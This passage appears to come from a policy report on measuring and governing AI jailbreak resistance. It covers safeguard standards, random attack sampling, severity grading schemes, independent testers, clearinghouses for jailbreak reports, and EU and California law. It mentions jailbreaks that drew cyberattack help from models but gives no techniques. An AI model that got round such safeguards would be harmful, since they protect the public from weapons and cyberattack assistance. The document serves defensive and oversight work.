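FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard, which showed that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered attack of certain common kinds should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use, so it doesn't set a pass mark that nobody can reach.

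Drawing attacks at random from a published set tells developers what a test will cover but not which attacks it will use. Timm and colleagues list 67 building blocks that testers can combine into more than 100 million attacks. A developer that blocked only the exact attacks from the last test would gain almost nothing in the next, because the testers could draw new ones. Random draws also seem to find the right weak points. For the two weaker models, the ten combinations of model and domain ranked almost identically under random attacks and attacks designed by an expert (a rank correlation of 0.93).

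The standard would give developers below it good reason to copy their competitors' defences, particularly if governments made compliance a condition of buying their products, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests. But it would give developers already above it no further reason to improve. Like the leaderboard, version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, so a model that passes may still be breakable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models FAR.AI couldn't break.

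FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences develop. Gasser and colleagues would make such revisions compulsory by having every major evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone confirms that it still measures what it was meant to. An expiry date would stop a developer from advertising a pass against attacks that had become easy to block.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

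After the US government took Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, the company proposed a common way to grade jailbreaks. It outlined four criteria on 30 June 2026, and a fuller draft followed in July. The criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain), how many different offensive tasks it works on (breadth), how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack (ease of weaponization), and how easily an attacker could obtain it (discoverability).

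In the July draft, the scores on these criteria add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Graders may raise the calculated level, for example if no fix will be available soon, but may not lower it. The framework covers only hacking. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed an industry scale that also grades capability gain and scope.

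A developer judged by severity would concentrate on jailbreaks that give attackers something new, and would have less reason to block routine security work. An average of the severity levels would be misleading, because each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A developer with ten level 1 jailbreaks would average 1, while a developer with nine at level 0 and one at level 4 (critical) would average 0.4. But if each level is five times as serious as the one below, the level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak, so it outweighs all ten of the first developer's. Publishing the number of jailbreaks at each level would avoid this problem.

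The criteria could also create perverse incentives. A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do, including other AI models. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain now, because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to estimate the additional harm from one jailbreak. But if several companies' models could all be broken to get the same dangerous help, each company could argue that its own jailbreak added nothing.

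Discoverability has a similar problem. A jailbreak scores zero on this measure if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a developer could lower its grade by getting the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The lower grade may accurately reflect the immediate risk, but it rewards the secrecy that researchers already complain about.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a reasonable start, but warns that the field could repeat the mistakes made with CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. It cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and notes that CVSS ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the flaw exposes. It argues that the jailbreak criteria will also need to account for where a model is used, because a jailbroken customer-service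 chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is identical. It also expects people to question the credibility of a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades. Its author helped found a competing scale at OWASP, a software-security organization, and names OWASP's scale as the most natural place for the work.

Who owns the scale seems the more serious question. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so the finding would probably have received a very low grade. That grade might have settled the dispute in Anthropic's favour, which is a good reason for somebody else to apply the scale. Moving it to the Frontier Model Forum doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest, since developers run the forum.

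CNAS proposed a rival scale four days before Anthropic's outline, in which government agencies would do the grading. Its criteria are how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and autonomous work, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could obtain it. The second criterion partly addresses Resilient Cyber's concern about context, because a jailbreak that works on an autonomous agent would rank above one that works only on a single question. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would accept grading by developers if each published its criteria and researchers could appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would publish how often it did so.

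### Testers who may publish

All these measures work better if the developer doesn't control the search. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

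OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Under either arrangement, a developer can't avoid bad news by testing less. Its best response is to fix weaknesses before the testers find them. But it still influences the result by choosing the testers and, in OpenAI's case, by agreeing on the scope. If no agreement covers fraud, for instance, better safeguards against fraud won't improve the developer's results. Testers may also hesitate to embarrass a company that could end their access, which is one reason Gasser and colleagues recommend several evaluators with different incentives. Publishing the scope of each agreement, and the number and type of redactions, would let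 readers judge how independent a report was.

These arrangements don't help researchers who find a jailbreak but have no agreement. For them, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, with a deadline before publication. It would then help researchers publish, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and report how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

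CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, is a precedent for reporting AI flaws. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but developers still choose whether to respond. CNAS instead proposes that two federal bodies, CAISI and the NSA, receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks and try them on other companies' models. Government agencies could act more forcefully on a severe finding, but developers might volunteer less information to officials who could take their products off the market.

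The clearinghouse's statistics would also create incentives. A developer judged on how quickly it fixes jailbreaks would be tempted to block only the reported prompt, so a jailbreak should count as fixed only when variants that the clearinghouse has held back also fail. Simple counts of reported jailbreaks would be unfair to companies that have popular models or pay well for reports, because more people would be searching for jailbreaks in their models. Such counts might encourage a company to cut its bounties. Dividing the count by an estimate of search effort would help, though nobody can easily observe how many people tried and failed.

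Some details should stay private under any of these designs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggests that public reports could include overall results, broad categories of attack, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitized examples. It would base decisions about publishing further details on how severe a weakness is, whether the attack works on other models, and how easily developers can fix it. Reports on open-weight models need particular caution because developers can't patch every copy. Testers can still publish an attempt curve or a cost to break, because readers can use either figure without knowing how the attacks worked.

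### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, explains what this involves. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to break them, and for tests that reflect what realistic attackers could do. It also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Companies send the full results to the EU AI Office. They publish only a summary, where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive details. The code doesn't specify a headline figure, so two developers could both comply while publishing results that can't be compared.

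California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but must describe what they removed and why. The law doesn't specify any adversarial test or require an outside audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. These are mostly events that have caused harm or a loss of control, so a researcher's discovery of a universal jailbreak wouldn't normally count.

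A self-interested developer would comply with both regimes by doing the testing they require and publishing the most favourable summary they allow. The European system can put more pressure on developers to address tail failures, because officials see the full report and can ask for more. The Californian law lets the public hold a company to its promise, but the company largely decides what to promise.

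US federal policy has relied on voluntary cooperation and, in the case of Fable 5, sudden intervention. An executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. After the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse, give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and tell officials about significant jailbreaks. It said the common standard it hoped to develop would be voluntary, but it also called for binding rules across the industry. On 3 July, Axios reported that a lot of work remained on a framework for approving future models.

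During the dispute, Axios mentioned the option of requiring that Anthropic's models be impossible to jailbreak. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible attack. Such a rule would therefore either keep every model off the market or lead officials to enforce it selectively. A developer would also get no credit for raising the cost to break from $58 to $14,000, although that could stop many attackers.

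### The designs compared

Gasser and colleagues argue against combining safety results into a single score, because a single score hides the trade-offs between them. They prefer several measures that constrain each other. For example, a developer that blocked every doubtful request would do well on cost to break but badly on over-refusal. However, a developer with several measures can advertise whichever figure flatters it. Requiring every developer to report the same set of measures together would prevent that.

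| Design | What a self-interested developer would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed published test | Improve on the listed tasks | No reward for work on anything else |
| Hidden random test | Work on whatever it thinks might come up, in proportion to the odds | Noisy results, and the test leaks with repetition |
| Concealed weights | Spread its effort across all the listed subjects | Works only on developers that dislike risk |
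| Full attempt curve | Fix both very weak prompts and moderately weak ones | Depends on the strength of the attacker |
| Cost to break, adjusted for search effort | Keep searching, and make attacks more expensive | Needs a pool of attacks that the developer didn't choose |
| Minimum standard | Copy competitors' defences until it passes | No reward above the minimum |
| Severity grades | Fix the jailbreaks that give attackers the most new capability | Developers may grade themselves, and can point to rivals' weak models |
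| Outside testers with publication rights | Fix weaknesses before the testers find them | Developers choose the testers and can redact |
| Clearinghouse with public statistics | Fix reported jailbreaks quickly | Encourages narrow patches, and counts depend on how many people search |
| Legal duty to publish a summary | Do the required tests and present them favourably | Results are hard to compare |
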